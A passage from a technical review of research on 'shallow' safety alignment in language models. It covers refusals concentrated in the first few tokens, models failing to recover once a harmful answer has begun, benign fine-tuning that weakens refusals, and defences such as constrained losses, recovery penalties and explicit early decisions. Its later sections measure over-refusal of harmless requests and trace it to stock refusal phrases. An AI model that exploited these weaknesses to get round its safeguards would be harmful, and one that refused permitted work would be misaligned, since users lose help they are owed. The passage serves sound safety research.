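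Zhang and colleagues also provide more recent evidence on the original problem, from models released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 returned to a refusal less than a quarter of the time when it was a hundred tokens into a harmful answer. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models rarely recovered either. The behaviour that Qi and colleagues described therefore also occurs in newer models than the ones they tested, although these results are not KL measurements.

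### Signs of harm later in a response

A model that fails to stop a harmful answer may still represent it as harmful. To test this, Zhang and colleagues inserted the fixed tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at various points within a response and recorded the activations there. They trained a simple classifier on these activations, sampled every 25 tokens from harmful and benign responses of up to 500 tokens. It separated the two with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Activations at the last ordinary token of the response distinguished them much less well, and in the plots for Llama-3.1-8B these activations became harder to separate as the response went on.

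They built two safeguards on this finding. One stops a response when the classifier detects harm, and it caught nearly all harmful answers at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens. The other uses no classifier. At regular intervals, it inserts the turn-opening tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If these contain a refusal, the program sends the refusal to the user and ends the response; otherwise it discards them and continues the response. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even 500 tokens into a harmful answer.

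Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned models have an innate sense of harm that they don't use during ordinary generation. A simpler explanation for the second safeguard is that the inserted tokens create another start of a turn, where the model does what safety training taught it to do at the first one, now with a harmful text in front of it that makes the harm easier to recognize. If that is right, the result supports Qi and colleagues' view that refusal is tied to the start of a response. The result does count against a stronger version of that view, in which the model has no usable information about harm after the opening.

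### Giving weight to tokens instead of positions

Recovery training treats all the words of a refusal alike, although some of them do much more than others to turn a response around. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, propose a method called W-DOOR that gives these words extra weight wherever they occur. Its refusal term is

−Σₜ wₜ log P(yₜ | x, h₁, …, h_k, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

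where y is the refusal and h again a harmful answer that has already begun. The weight compares two models:

wₜ = [ P*(yₜ | …) / P_ref(yₜ | …) ]^(1/τ)

P* represents an ideally safe model, and P_ref is the reference model. Since no ideally safe model exists, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a DPO-trained model in its place. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights differ. If τ is 1 and the safer model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60 where the reference model gives it 0.20, the weight is 3. A later word with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 has a weight of about 1.02, so training hardly emphasises it.

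"Sorry" can get a high weight at the start of a refusal, as can "However" where a response changes course. Many of these tokens come first in ordinary refusals, so it is hard to tell from a KL curve whether position or wording matters more. W-DOOR is based on the assumption that wording matters independently of position.

Of the method's two other terms, one lowers the probability of harmful answers relative to the reference model, and the other preserves ordinary responses. Zhao and colleagues separate the push towards refusals from the push away from harmful answers because DPO weakens both together once the refusal's probability has risen enough relative to the harmful answer's, even if the refusal is still not very likely. In their loss, without the token weights, the push towards the refusal stays constant.

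They tested the approach on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report that it made both models more resistant to misuse. The method could also increase false refusals, because it strengthens the same tokens that an unlikelihood penalty would weaken. The training examples are harmful requests, but a higher probability of "Sorry" could spread to harmless requests that look similar.

### Protecting the first five tokens

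A second test of the argument starts from the opposite direction. If safety depends on the opening, then keeping the opening as it is should preserve safety while the rest of the model's behaviour changes. Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues designed a loss to prevent that:

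−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] )

P_aligned is a fixed copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss limits change at position t. When βₜ is small, the loss behaves like ordinary fine-tuning. When it is large, raising a token's probability above its value under P_aligned barely reduces the loss.

The gradient shows how this works. At each position it equals the ordinary gradient times

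2σ( −βₜ log [ P(yₜ | …) / P_aligned(yₜ | …) ] )

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its old value. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token becomes ten times as probable as before, the factor is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. The first token is therefore freer to change than the next four.

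Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on three harmless datasets with the ordinary loss and, separately, with the constrained one. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of the model's outputs on the safety benchmark were harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful outputs, ordinary loss | Harmful outputs, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
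| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Training the model to summarise chats made it much less safe, and constraining a few token positions prevented most of the damage. The constraint barely lowered task scores on two of the datasets. On GSM8K, where the model started at 25.5, the constraint reduced the gain from training by about a quarter.

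The result for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT is less informative. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised its rate of harmful outputs only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, so the constraint had almost nothing to prevent. For harmless fine-tuning, the evidence therefore comes largely from one model from 2023.

The constraint can protect justified refusals during unrelated training, but it would also tend to preserve false ones. A developer who wants a model to answer the question about killing a Python process has to make "To" more probable at the first position and "I" less probable. The loss resists such changes over the first five tokens, whether the refusal is justified or mistaken.

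### Making the early decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the importance of the opening, which Qi and colleagues treat as a defect. If a few early tokens determine the rest of a response, a developer can have the model open with a considered decision instead of a stock phrase. The paper's models first write a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply.

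The decision is a plain label, so a simple rule can check it during reinforcement learning. In one version of the method, the model gets a reward of 1 if it chooses "refuse" in a conversation known to be harmful or "comply" in one known to be benign, and 0 otherwise. It must also write a reply, because otherwise it could get the reward by choosing "refuse" and writing nothing.

Ma and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence between each model before and after this training, using the same instructions both times. The divergence spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Both versions had already gone through ordinary safety training, so this does not repeat the original measurement, but it does show that the largest changes can fall on an explicit judgement instead of an apology. The judgement also affects the reply. When they forced the decision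 to be "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before this training.

The table gives results for the version with the simple rule. The safety figures are averages over five benchmarks of conversations with several turns.

| Model | Version | Safe responses | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| | New format, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% |
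| | New format, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| | New format, no training | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| | New format, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% |

The gains in safety are large. But false refusals doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen, which is a bigger loss of helpfulness than the modest one Ma and colleagues describe. Adding more benign conversations to the training data reduced false refusals only slightly. An explicit decision evidently doesn't make a model good at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

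The assessment seems to help limit false refusals. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept the decision, false refusals rose further, while safety fell only a little. Removing the decision reduced safety much more. So a model can become considerably safer by committing to a decision early, but it needs some reasoning first to make the right one.

### How much the training method matters

Developers use several methods of safety training, but the argument does not distinguish between them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three, applying each to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning to the examples, explaining why a request was safe or harmful before the response. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like DPO, trains on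 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of harmful outputs on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms. The second is the percentage of false refusals on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
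| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most harmful outputs and the most false refusals in all three models. Including reasoning in the training examples reduced both, so the two errors do not have to trade off. The false-refusal figures come from matching phrases and may be too low. ORPO needed a different training set, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, so its results reflect the data as well as the method.

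Nguyen and colleagues looked at how the strength of the refusal direction varied across layers. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked in particular layers after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after fine-tuning with reasoning. In Gemma, it instead rose in the late layers after ORPO.

These measurements don't test Qi and colleagues' first premise because they concern layers and components, not positions in a response. A model could spread its refusal computation over many layers and still carry it out only at the first token. The measurements do fit the sustained divergence that *SAVeR$^2$* produced with reasoning-based training. A model that learns to explain its judgement before responding must learn more than an opening phrase. Shallowness may thus be a feature of short, uniform refusal examples more than of safety training in general.

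### Whether depth is the right measure

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition of shallow alignment. The aligned model must closely match the safety training data before some position t₁ and closely match the base model after some later position t₂. The definition puts no upper limit on t₂, so a model that differed from its base for a thousand tokens would still qualify. One therefore has to judge how early t₂ must be for the alignment to count as shallow.

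Lyu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They think depth is a symptom of autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that writes one token at a time to continue in whatever direction the text is already going. They measured this in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the 256 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token in the given text rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The later probabilities were around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next.

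This tendency explains why the opening has so much influence without assuming that the first positions are special in themselves. They matter because the text has no direction yet. The explanation also predicts that a model could change direction later if something disturbed the text, and Lyu and colleagues found that even a long refusal can give way to a harmful answer. Extending protection from five tokens to a hundred would not remove that possibility.

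If they are right, the useful quantity is the probability that a model abandons a harmful answer, measured from many different points in a response. The recovery tests by Qi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring it. Per-token KL divergence measures it only indirectly, because two models can choose very different words and still both continue the harmful answer.

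## Why training changes the first tokens most

Safety training mostly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response. Researchers have given three main reasons: the training examples lack refusals that start partway through a response, a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, and the opening of a response usually determines whether it is harmful. These reasons are compatible, but each rests on its own assumptions and fits some training methods better than others.

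A training program computes how the loss would change if it slightly changed each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient, and the program moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. A token position that adds little to the gradient therefore has little influence on what the model learns.

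### Missing examples

Qi, Panda and colleagues attributed this pattern to the training data, which rarely include a refusal that starts partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, how rare these examples are depends on how often the model already refuses. Suppose it refuses 99.9% of harmful requests when reinforcement learning begins, and generates 100,000 responses to such requests during training. Only about 100 of them start as something other than a refusal, and only those can teach the model anything about stopping later.

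The argument assumes that a model doesn't generalise from refusing at the start to refusing in the middle. That isn't obvious, since the network uses the same parameters at every position and can attend to the harmful request from any position. The models tested so far recover poorly, which suggests that they generalise only weakly.

For reinforcement learning, the argument also depends on the model refusing reliably from the start. A model that often complies at first will get low scores for many harmful answers. But a low score for a whole answer doesn't identify where the model should have stopped, and changing the first token is enough to avoid the low score.

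The lack of recovery examples in the training data explains why adding a few hundred helped so much, but it doesn't explain what happens to the later words of ordinary refusals, which are in the data and carry the same weight in the loss as the first word.

### Predictable continuations

Lyu and colleagues attribute the small change in later tokens to autoregressive consistency. They formally define this to mean that for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every next token of a training response a probability above 1 − ε. This is informative only if t_c comes early, because a t_c beyond the end of the response satisfies the definition trivially.

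The argument starts from the softmax function. If pⱼ is the probability of token j and zᵢ the logit of token i, then

∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise

The table of these derivatives for all pairs of tokens is the softmax Jacobian, A. When one token is nearly certain, every entry is close to zero, because each contains either a tiny probability or the small gap between the largest one and 1. Lyu and colleagues measure the overall size of the table by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and show that

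‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

The middle expression, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², is the sum of A's eigenvalues. They all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their sum, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because one token has a probability above 1 − ε.

The logits depend in turn on the parameters, θ. If C is an upper limit on how strongly they do, the chain rule gives

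‖∂p/∂θ‖ < C√(2ε)

A small change in the parameters therefore hardly affects the probabilities at late positions. As a result, late tokens contribute little to the gradient, and updates driven by early tokens barely change the late probabilities. Such updates also barely change the late probabilities in harmful answers, provided that the base model predicts their continuations with equal confidence.

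In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a token is −log p. Its derivative is −(∂p/∂θ)/p, so a late token contributes at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient. When ε is 0.01, that is about 0.14C.

The DPO gradient consists of the same kind of terms. Apart from its sign, it is

β σ(−βk) [ Σₜ ∂log P(rₜ | …)/∂θ − Σₜ ∂log P(hₜ | …)/∂θ ]

where r is the refusal, h is the harmful answer, and k is the difference between their log-ratios in the DPO loss. The factor σ(−βk) lies between 0 and 1 and starts at one half, so the limit for supervised fine-tuning carries over to the late tokens of both responses. The same reasoning applies when developers use DPO against false refusals. If a refusal is the rejected response to the question about killing a Python process, training should mostly lower the probability of "I" and barely change that of "cannot" after "I".

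These limits hold for the first step of training. Lyu and colleagues extend them to later steps by showing, by induction, that late tokens become only slightly less certain with each step. Their proof requires the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps to stay below a threshold. This condition partly explains the result, because it caps how far the parameters can move in total, and a model whose parameters hardly move changes little at any position.

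The near-certainty assumption is a bigger problem. The measured probabilities were only around 0.5, so Lyu and colleagues claim support only for a weaker version of it. But at ε = 0.5, the limit for supervised fine-tuning is 2C, and no token can exceed about 1.41C, however surprising it is, so the proof rules nothing out.

A direct calculation is more informative. The derivative of −log p with respect to the correct token's own logit is p − 1, so the size of the push is 1 − p:

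| Probability of the correct token | Push on its logit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (an unlikely first token) | 0.95 |
| 0.50 (the measured average later on) | 0.50 |
| 0.99 (the case in the proof) | 0.01 |

A typical later token would thus get about half the training signal of the first, and a refusal can have dozens of later tokens. Their predictability weakens the signal but, at the measured probabilities, doesn't remove it.

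The average may also combine predictable and unpredictable words. In a refusal, "cannot" is probably close to certain after "I", while the word that names the reason is much harder to predict. If so, the gradient is concentrated on unpredictable words wherever they appear, much as Zhao and colleagues assumed when they gave extra weight to particular words. Long, reasoned refusals should then change a model at more positions than stock ones do, which fits the sustained divergence after the reasoning-based training in *SAVeR$^2$*. Recovery examples also fit, because "I cannot" is very unlikely in the middle of a harmful answer, so training on it there produces a large gradient. An unlikelihood penalty reverses the pattern, since its gradient on a token grows with that token's probability.

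### When the opening settles the harm

Lyu and colleagues analyse training on fixed texts. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses a model that learns from its own responses, as in RLHF. The work is purely theoretical. It assumes that a function Harm(y) gives every complete response a score from 0 to 1, and that training minimises

λ E[Harm(y)] + KL(P ‖ P_base)

The average is over responses the model generates, and λ sets the pressure against harm relative to the penalty for leaving the base model.

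Conditional expected harm, hₜ, is the average harm of a response given its first t tokens, if the model writes the rest. Before the response begins, it is simply the average harm, h₀. Each new token may raise or lower it. The harm information at position t is the average squared size of that change:

Iₜ = E[ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)² ]

Consider a model whose first token begins a refusal with probability 0.8, in which case the harm is 0. Otherwise, the second token makes the response harmful with probability 0.9 and harmless with probability 0.1. The average harm is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The first token moves the expected harm to either 0 or 0.9, and the second moves it from 0.9 to either 1 or 0:

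I₁ = 0.8 × (0 − 0.18)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.18)² = 0.1296

I₂ = 0.2 × [ 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² ] = 0.018

These add up to 0.1476, the total variance of harm (0.18 × 0.82). Young proves that harm information always adds up this way. Here the first token accounts for 88% of the total.

Harm information matters because it limits the gradient. The score function of a token is the gradient of its log probability, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm is

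∂E[Harm]/∂θ = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∂log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)/∂θ ) ]

where the covariance is over the choice of the next token. If some choices lead to more harm than others, training can reduce harm by making them less likely. If every choice leads to the same expected harm, there is nothing to gain. The size of the gradient at a position can grow no faster than the square root of Iₜ.

In the example, raising the logit of the refusal token lowers expected harm at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. Lowering the logit of the harmful second token does so at a rate of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018, an eighth as much. The same example illustrates the missing-examples argument. If training raises the refusal probability to 0.99, the rate for the second token falls to 0.0009, a twentieth of what it was, even though a response that doesn't open with a refusal still turns out harmful nine times in ten.

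Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine the harm of the whole response. After position k, expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, so its covariance with the score function is zero. Later positions therefore contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

### Whether standard training can go deeper

From this result, Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. That is too strong, for several reasons.

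The zero-gradient theorem concerns the average harm of whole responses that the model itself generates. Young counts DPO among the methods it covers, because DPO also optimises a score for whole responses under a KL penalty. But developers usually apply DPO to a fixed set of responses, and its gradient has a term for every token, including tokens after the response's harm is already determined. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning. The terms for these later tokens may be small, for the reasons Lyu and colleagues give, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

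The gradient at later positions is also exactly zero only if the first few tokens completely determine the harm. If harm depends on how much usable detail an answer contains, each further step can add to it, and the horizon may lie near the end of the response. If breaking off halfway makes a response harmless, no opening can completely determine the harm, because the softmax gives every token some probability, including those that begin a refusal. The gradient at later positions is then small, perhaps too small to matter, but a longer or better-designed training run could still use it. Young also analyses one prompt at a time, and the horizon may come much later for some prompts than for others.

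The paper also shows that once training has converged, the KL divergence from the base model at position t is at most of the order of λ²Iₜ, so positions with little harm information stay close to the base model. Young derives this bound for small λ, which means weak pressure against harm, but developers want stronger pressure for dangerous requests.

The best solution to Young's objective multiplies the base model's probability for each complete response by e^(−λ × Harm), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the example's original probabilities are the base model's and the pressure is strong (λ = 5), the probability that the first token is a refusal rises from 0.80 to 0.97. If the first token isn't a refusal, the probability that the second token makes the response harmful falls from 0.90 to 0.06.

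On responses that didn't open with a refusal, the KL divergence is about 1.96 at the second position and 0.14 at the first. Within the horizon, the ideal solution therefore changes the second token more than the first. A model that stays shallow there has failed to reach that solution, most likely because it seldom generates the responses it would need to learn from. Better optimisation, or more samples of those responses, could help. A third token, after the harm is settled, would keep its base probability at any λ, so Young's conclusion is right for that case.

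These models are transformers, which use the same parameters at every position, so training aimed at the first token can also change later ones, a further complication that Young discusses in an appendix. Such changes can produce a KL divergence past the horizon without making the model any more likely to recover. This is another reason to measure recovery directly instead of relying on the divergence.

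### A penalty for failing to recover

Since the standard objective gives no reason to change anything past the horizon, Young proposes adding one. The new term needs a set R of recovery tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", and a collection Q of harmful starts of various lengths. It penalises the model whenever its next token is unlikely to come from R:

μ E_Q[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) × (1 − P(yₜ in R | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ]

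The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, determines how quickly it fades with position. Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form:

log-odds of recovery = log-odds in the base model + μγ^(t−1)

Suppose the base model gives recovery tokens a total probability of 0.01 at some point in a harmful answer, or odds of 1 to 99. Raising the log-odds by 5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, and brings the probability to 0.60. If the probability starts at one in a million, the same increase brings it to only about 0.00015, and reaching 0.5 would take an increase of 13.8. The penalty is therefore least effective where the base model gives recovery tokens the lowest probability.

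Even a probability of 0.10 at each token gives the model a 65% chance of producing a recovery token within ten tokens. The fading of the shift matters more, because with μ at 5 and γ at 0.95, the shift at the fiftieth token is only 0.4, which raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.015. Setting γ to 1 prevents this, but the total divergence from the base model then keeps growing with the length of the response, and Young expects this to cause some loss of fluency or knowledge.

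Young presents the penalty as a theoretical justification for recovery examples. It is less precise than those examples, because the word "I" can continue a harmful answer as easily as interrupt one. Like W-DOOR, the penalty could also increase false refusals, because if the model doesn't distinguish the harmful starts in Q from harmless answers on similar subjects, it may learn to break off the harmless answers too. Young doesn't analyse false refusals but concedes that refusing mid-answer can be worse than finishing and adding context.

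The proposal still needs an experimental test. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into pretraining, describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

### Evidence of incomplete learning

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation, which they apply to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradient, while early tokens influence all later predictions and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss. In their view, safety training therefore starts to change the later positions but doesn't finish.

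On the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, the KL divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B was about 1.8 at the first positions and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. This repeats the shallow pattern on a newer model but doesn't show what causes it. The later value is also clearly above zero, as one would expect if training on the opening also affects later positions.

For a closer look, they counted base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does.

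| Positions | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 45 | 30 |
| From about the fifteenth | 35 | 25 |

Most of these tokens were punctuation, line breaks and common words with no harmful meaning. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment shifts a model's general style, and does so incompletely.

The counts of base-favoured tokens are weak evidence of where training fell short. Raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others, so even a fully trained model would have base-favoured tokens. The counts are also higher at the early positions, where training is supposed to have worked best. Bach and colleagues attribute the early ones to contention between the two models and the late ones to a lack of training, but the two causes cannot be distinguished from the counts alone. For these counts they also paired the base version of Llama-3.1-8B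 with the aligned version of Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, so some of the difference may be unrelated to alignment.

In a further experiment, the aligned model generated text with lowered scores for the tokens its base model favoured. Its divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the start and 6 later on, and it became much less likely to continue a harmful answer. But this procedure exaggerates the differences between the two models at every position, including the first, so it would probably help whether or not gradients weaken with position.

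A related training method penalises large logits for the same tokens. According to the appendix of an earlier version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), base-favoured tokens became more frequent after this training in all four models tested. Bach and colleagues take the increase as confirmation that the penalty works as designed. If the tokens were a sign of incomplete learning, they should have become rarer.

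The proposed cause, that gradients fade with position in all autoregressive training, is also too general. It would make every kind of fine-tuning shallow, yet the method in *SAVeR$^2$* changed a model throughout its responses to safety prompts. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, and plotting it during safety training would test the proposed cause much more directly than the counts do.

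### Preference signals in early tokens

The data may contribute in another way if the difference between the better and the worse response in preference training shows up early. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different group from Qi, Panda and colleagues, tested this on general preference data in *Shallow Preference Signals* by cutting off the ends of both responses in every pair. They trained reward models from a small Gemma model on the shortened pairs and tested them on the full responses in RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table gives the accuracy for each share of the response kept in training.

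| Training data | All | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Half of each response was about as good as the whole, and for RLHFlow it was better. Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets and people wrote those in SHP, so the effect doesn't depend on machine-written text.

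Accuracy shifted substantially in some categories, which the totals don't show. With 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%. Most of RLHFlow's gain also came from reasoning. Cutting the responses may have helped by removing misleading features such as length, apart from any benefit of keeping the informative part. Removing half of each response changed accuracy in the safety category by at most about two percentage points.

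Shortening the responses affected DPO in a similar way. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate was 21.5% before DPO, 24.9% after training on whole responses and 25.2% after training on half of each response. With a quarter of each response, it was 21.1%, so the benefit disappeared.

They also compared a Llama-3 8B model trained with iterative DPO to its supervised starting point on 1,000 instructions from Alpaca and UltraFeedback. The KL divergence between the two models was high over the first tokens and much lower afterwards, so the pattern also appears in general preference training, where few requests call for a refusal. In another test, the DPO model wrote the first part of each response and the starting model wrote the rest. This gave higher rewards for a given divergence than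 blending the two models' probabilities throughout, which suggests that a better opening somewhat improves the text that follows.

"Early" has a loose meaning in these experiments. Half of a 300-token response is 150 tokens, far more than a refusal opening, and the results got worse when only a third or a quarter remained. The experiments support the idea that the first half of a response contains more of the preference signal than the second, but not that five tokens are enough. A refusal paired with an answer is a more extreme case, because the first word usually distinguishes them. Preference training on such pairs could therefore get most of its signal from the opening, whether the aim is to teach warranted refusals or to remove false ones. Qi, Qiu and colleagues did not test those pairs separately.

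## How refusal templates cause false refusals, and how these are reduced

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so the wording of those tokens in the training data could affect which requests a model refuses. If every harmful request in the data gets a response beginning "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the model may learn to associate that opening with alarming words rather than harmful aims. Experiments that change only the training responses support this explanation. Developers can weaken the association by changing the training data, the model's activations, the decoding process, or what they reward.

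### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure false refusals with collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. People wrote the 250 requests in XSTest. GPT-4 generated the 300 in OKTest from alarming words, and people reviewed them. Another language model generated the 1,319 in OR-Bench, and several other models checked them. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often three open models refused the requests in each collection.

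| Model | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.2% | 25.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 17.6% | 27.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 9.7% | 30.6% |

Llama's rate is about thirteen times as high on OR-Bench as on XSTest. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. These figures come from a classifier model that read each response, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, searched for stock phrases and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 4% of OKTest requests. Searching for stock phrases misses refusals that are worded differently, which probably explains part of the gap.

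In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) hand-graded models' responses to 340 harmless requests, such as "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fully or partly refused 3.9% of them, and Meta's Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, refused 21.1%. The rate for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, is 27.4% in the paper's table but 57.2% in its text.

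Even the low figures include some responses that have little to do with safety. For example, a model that said it didn't know Harry Potter's social security number counted as partly refusing. About half of DeepSeek-R1's refusals came from questions about private details of fictional characters.

Refusals were much more common in longer conversations. Yuan, Nie and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as games and translation exercises, with 20 requests in each. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with just over 60% of the requests on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. Many of the requests are harmless only within their scenario, so refusing them is less clearly a mistake.

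All the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures don't establish how often the leading models of 2026 refuse harmless requests. They also don't give the refusal rate in ordinary use, because the test requests are meant to provoke refusals.

### Testing the stock statement as a cause

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim edited training data to test whether stock refusal statements cause false refusals. They took 256 responses from the safety-tuning dataset of Bianchi and colleagues and used a Llama model to separate each refusal statement from the reason that followed it. They then built several versions of the responses and fine-tuned four base models on each version separately. Each version also included the same 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

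The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after each kind of training. Higher is better for XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless requests, and lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful ones. A partial or overcautious answer to a harmless request did not count as compliance.

| Training responses | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
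|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

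Removing the statement raised compliance on XSTest from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. In Mistral-7B, XSTest compliance rose from 49% to 75%, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. The gain on harmless requests was much larger than the loss of safety. On four collections of adversarially worded requests, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on both parts.

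A model trained on reasons alone still declines harmful requests, but without a stock phrase. When asked how to blow up a house, it began its response with "It is highly illegal and dangerous." It gave cheerful instructions for blowing up a balloon, a request that the model trained on both statements and reasons refused.

Moving the statement to the middle or end of the response also reduced false refusals. Kim and Kim kept the rest of the wording as close as possible to the original, so most of this difference must come from the statement's position. But compliance on XSTest was still 11 percentage points lower with the statement at the end than with no statement.

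Most surprisingly, "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance almost as far as a refusal statement did, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Apparently, only the safety responses began with it. If so, the model could learn it as a marker of refusal, and any fixed opening used only for refusals would have much the same effect as "I'm sorry". Varying the refusal statement helped, but not as much as removing it.

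This fits the argument that training mostly affects the opening of the response. When refusals share a stock opening, training on all 256 safety examples raises the probability of the same few tokens, and the model can lower its loss by linking those tokens to words such as "kill". Refusals that open with a reason begin in many different ways, so no single token's probability rises as much.

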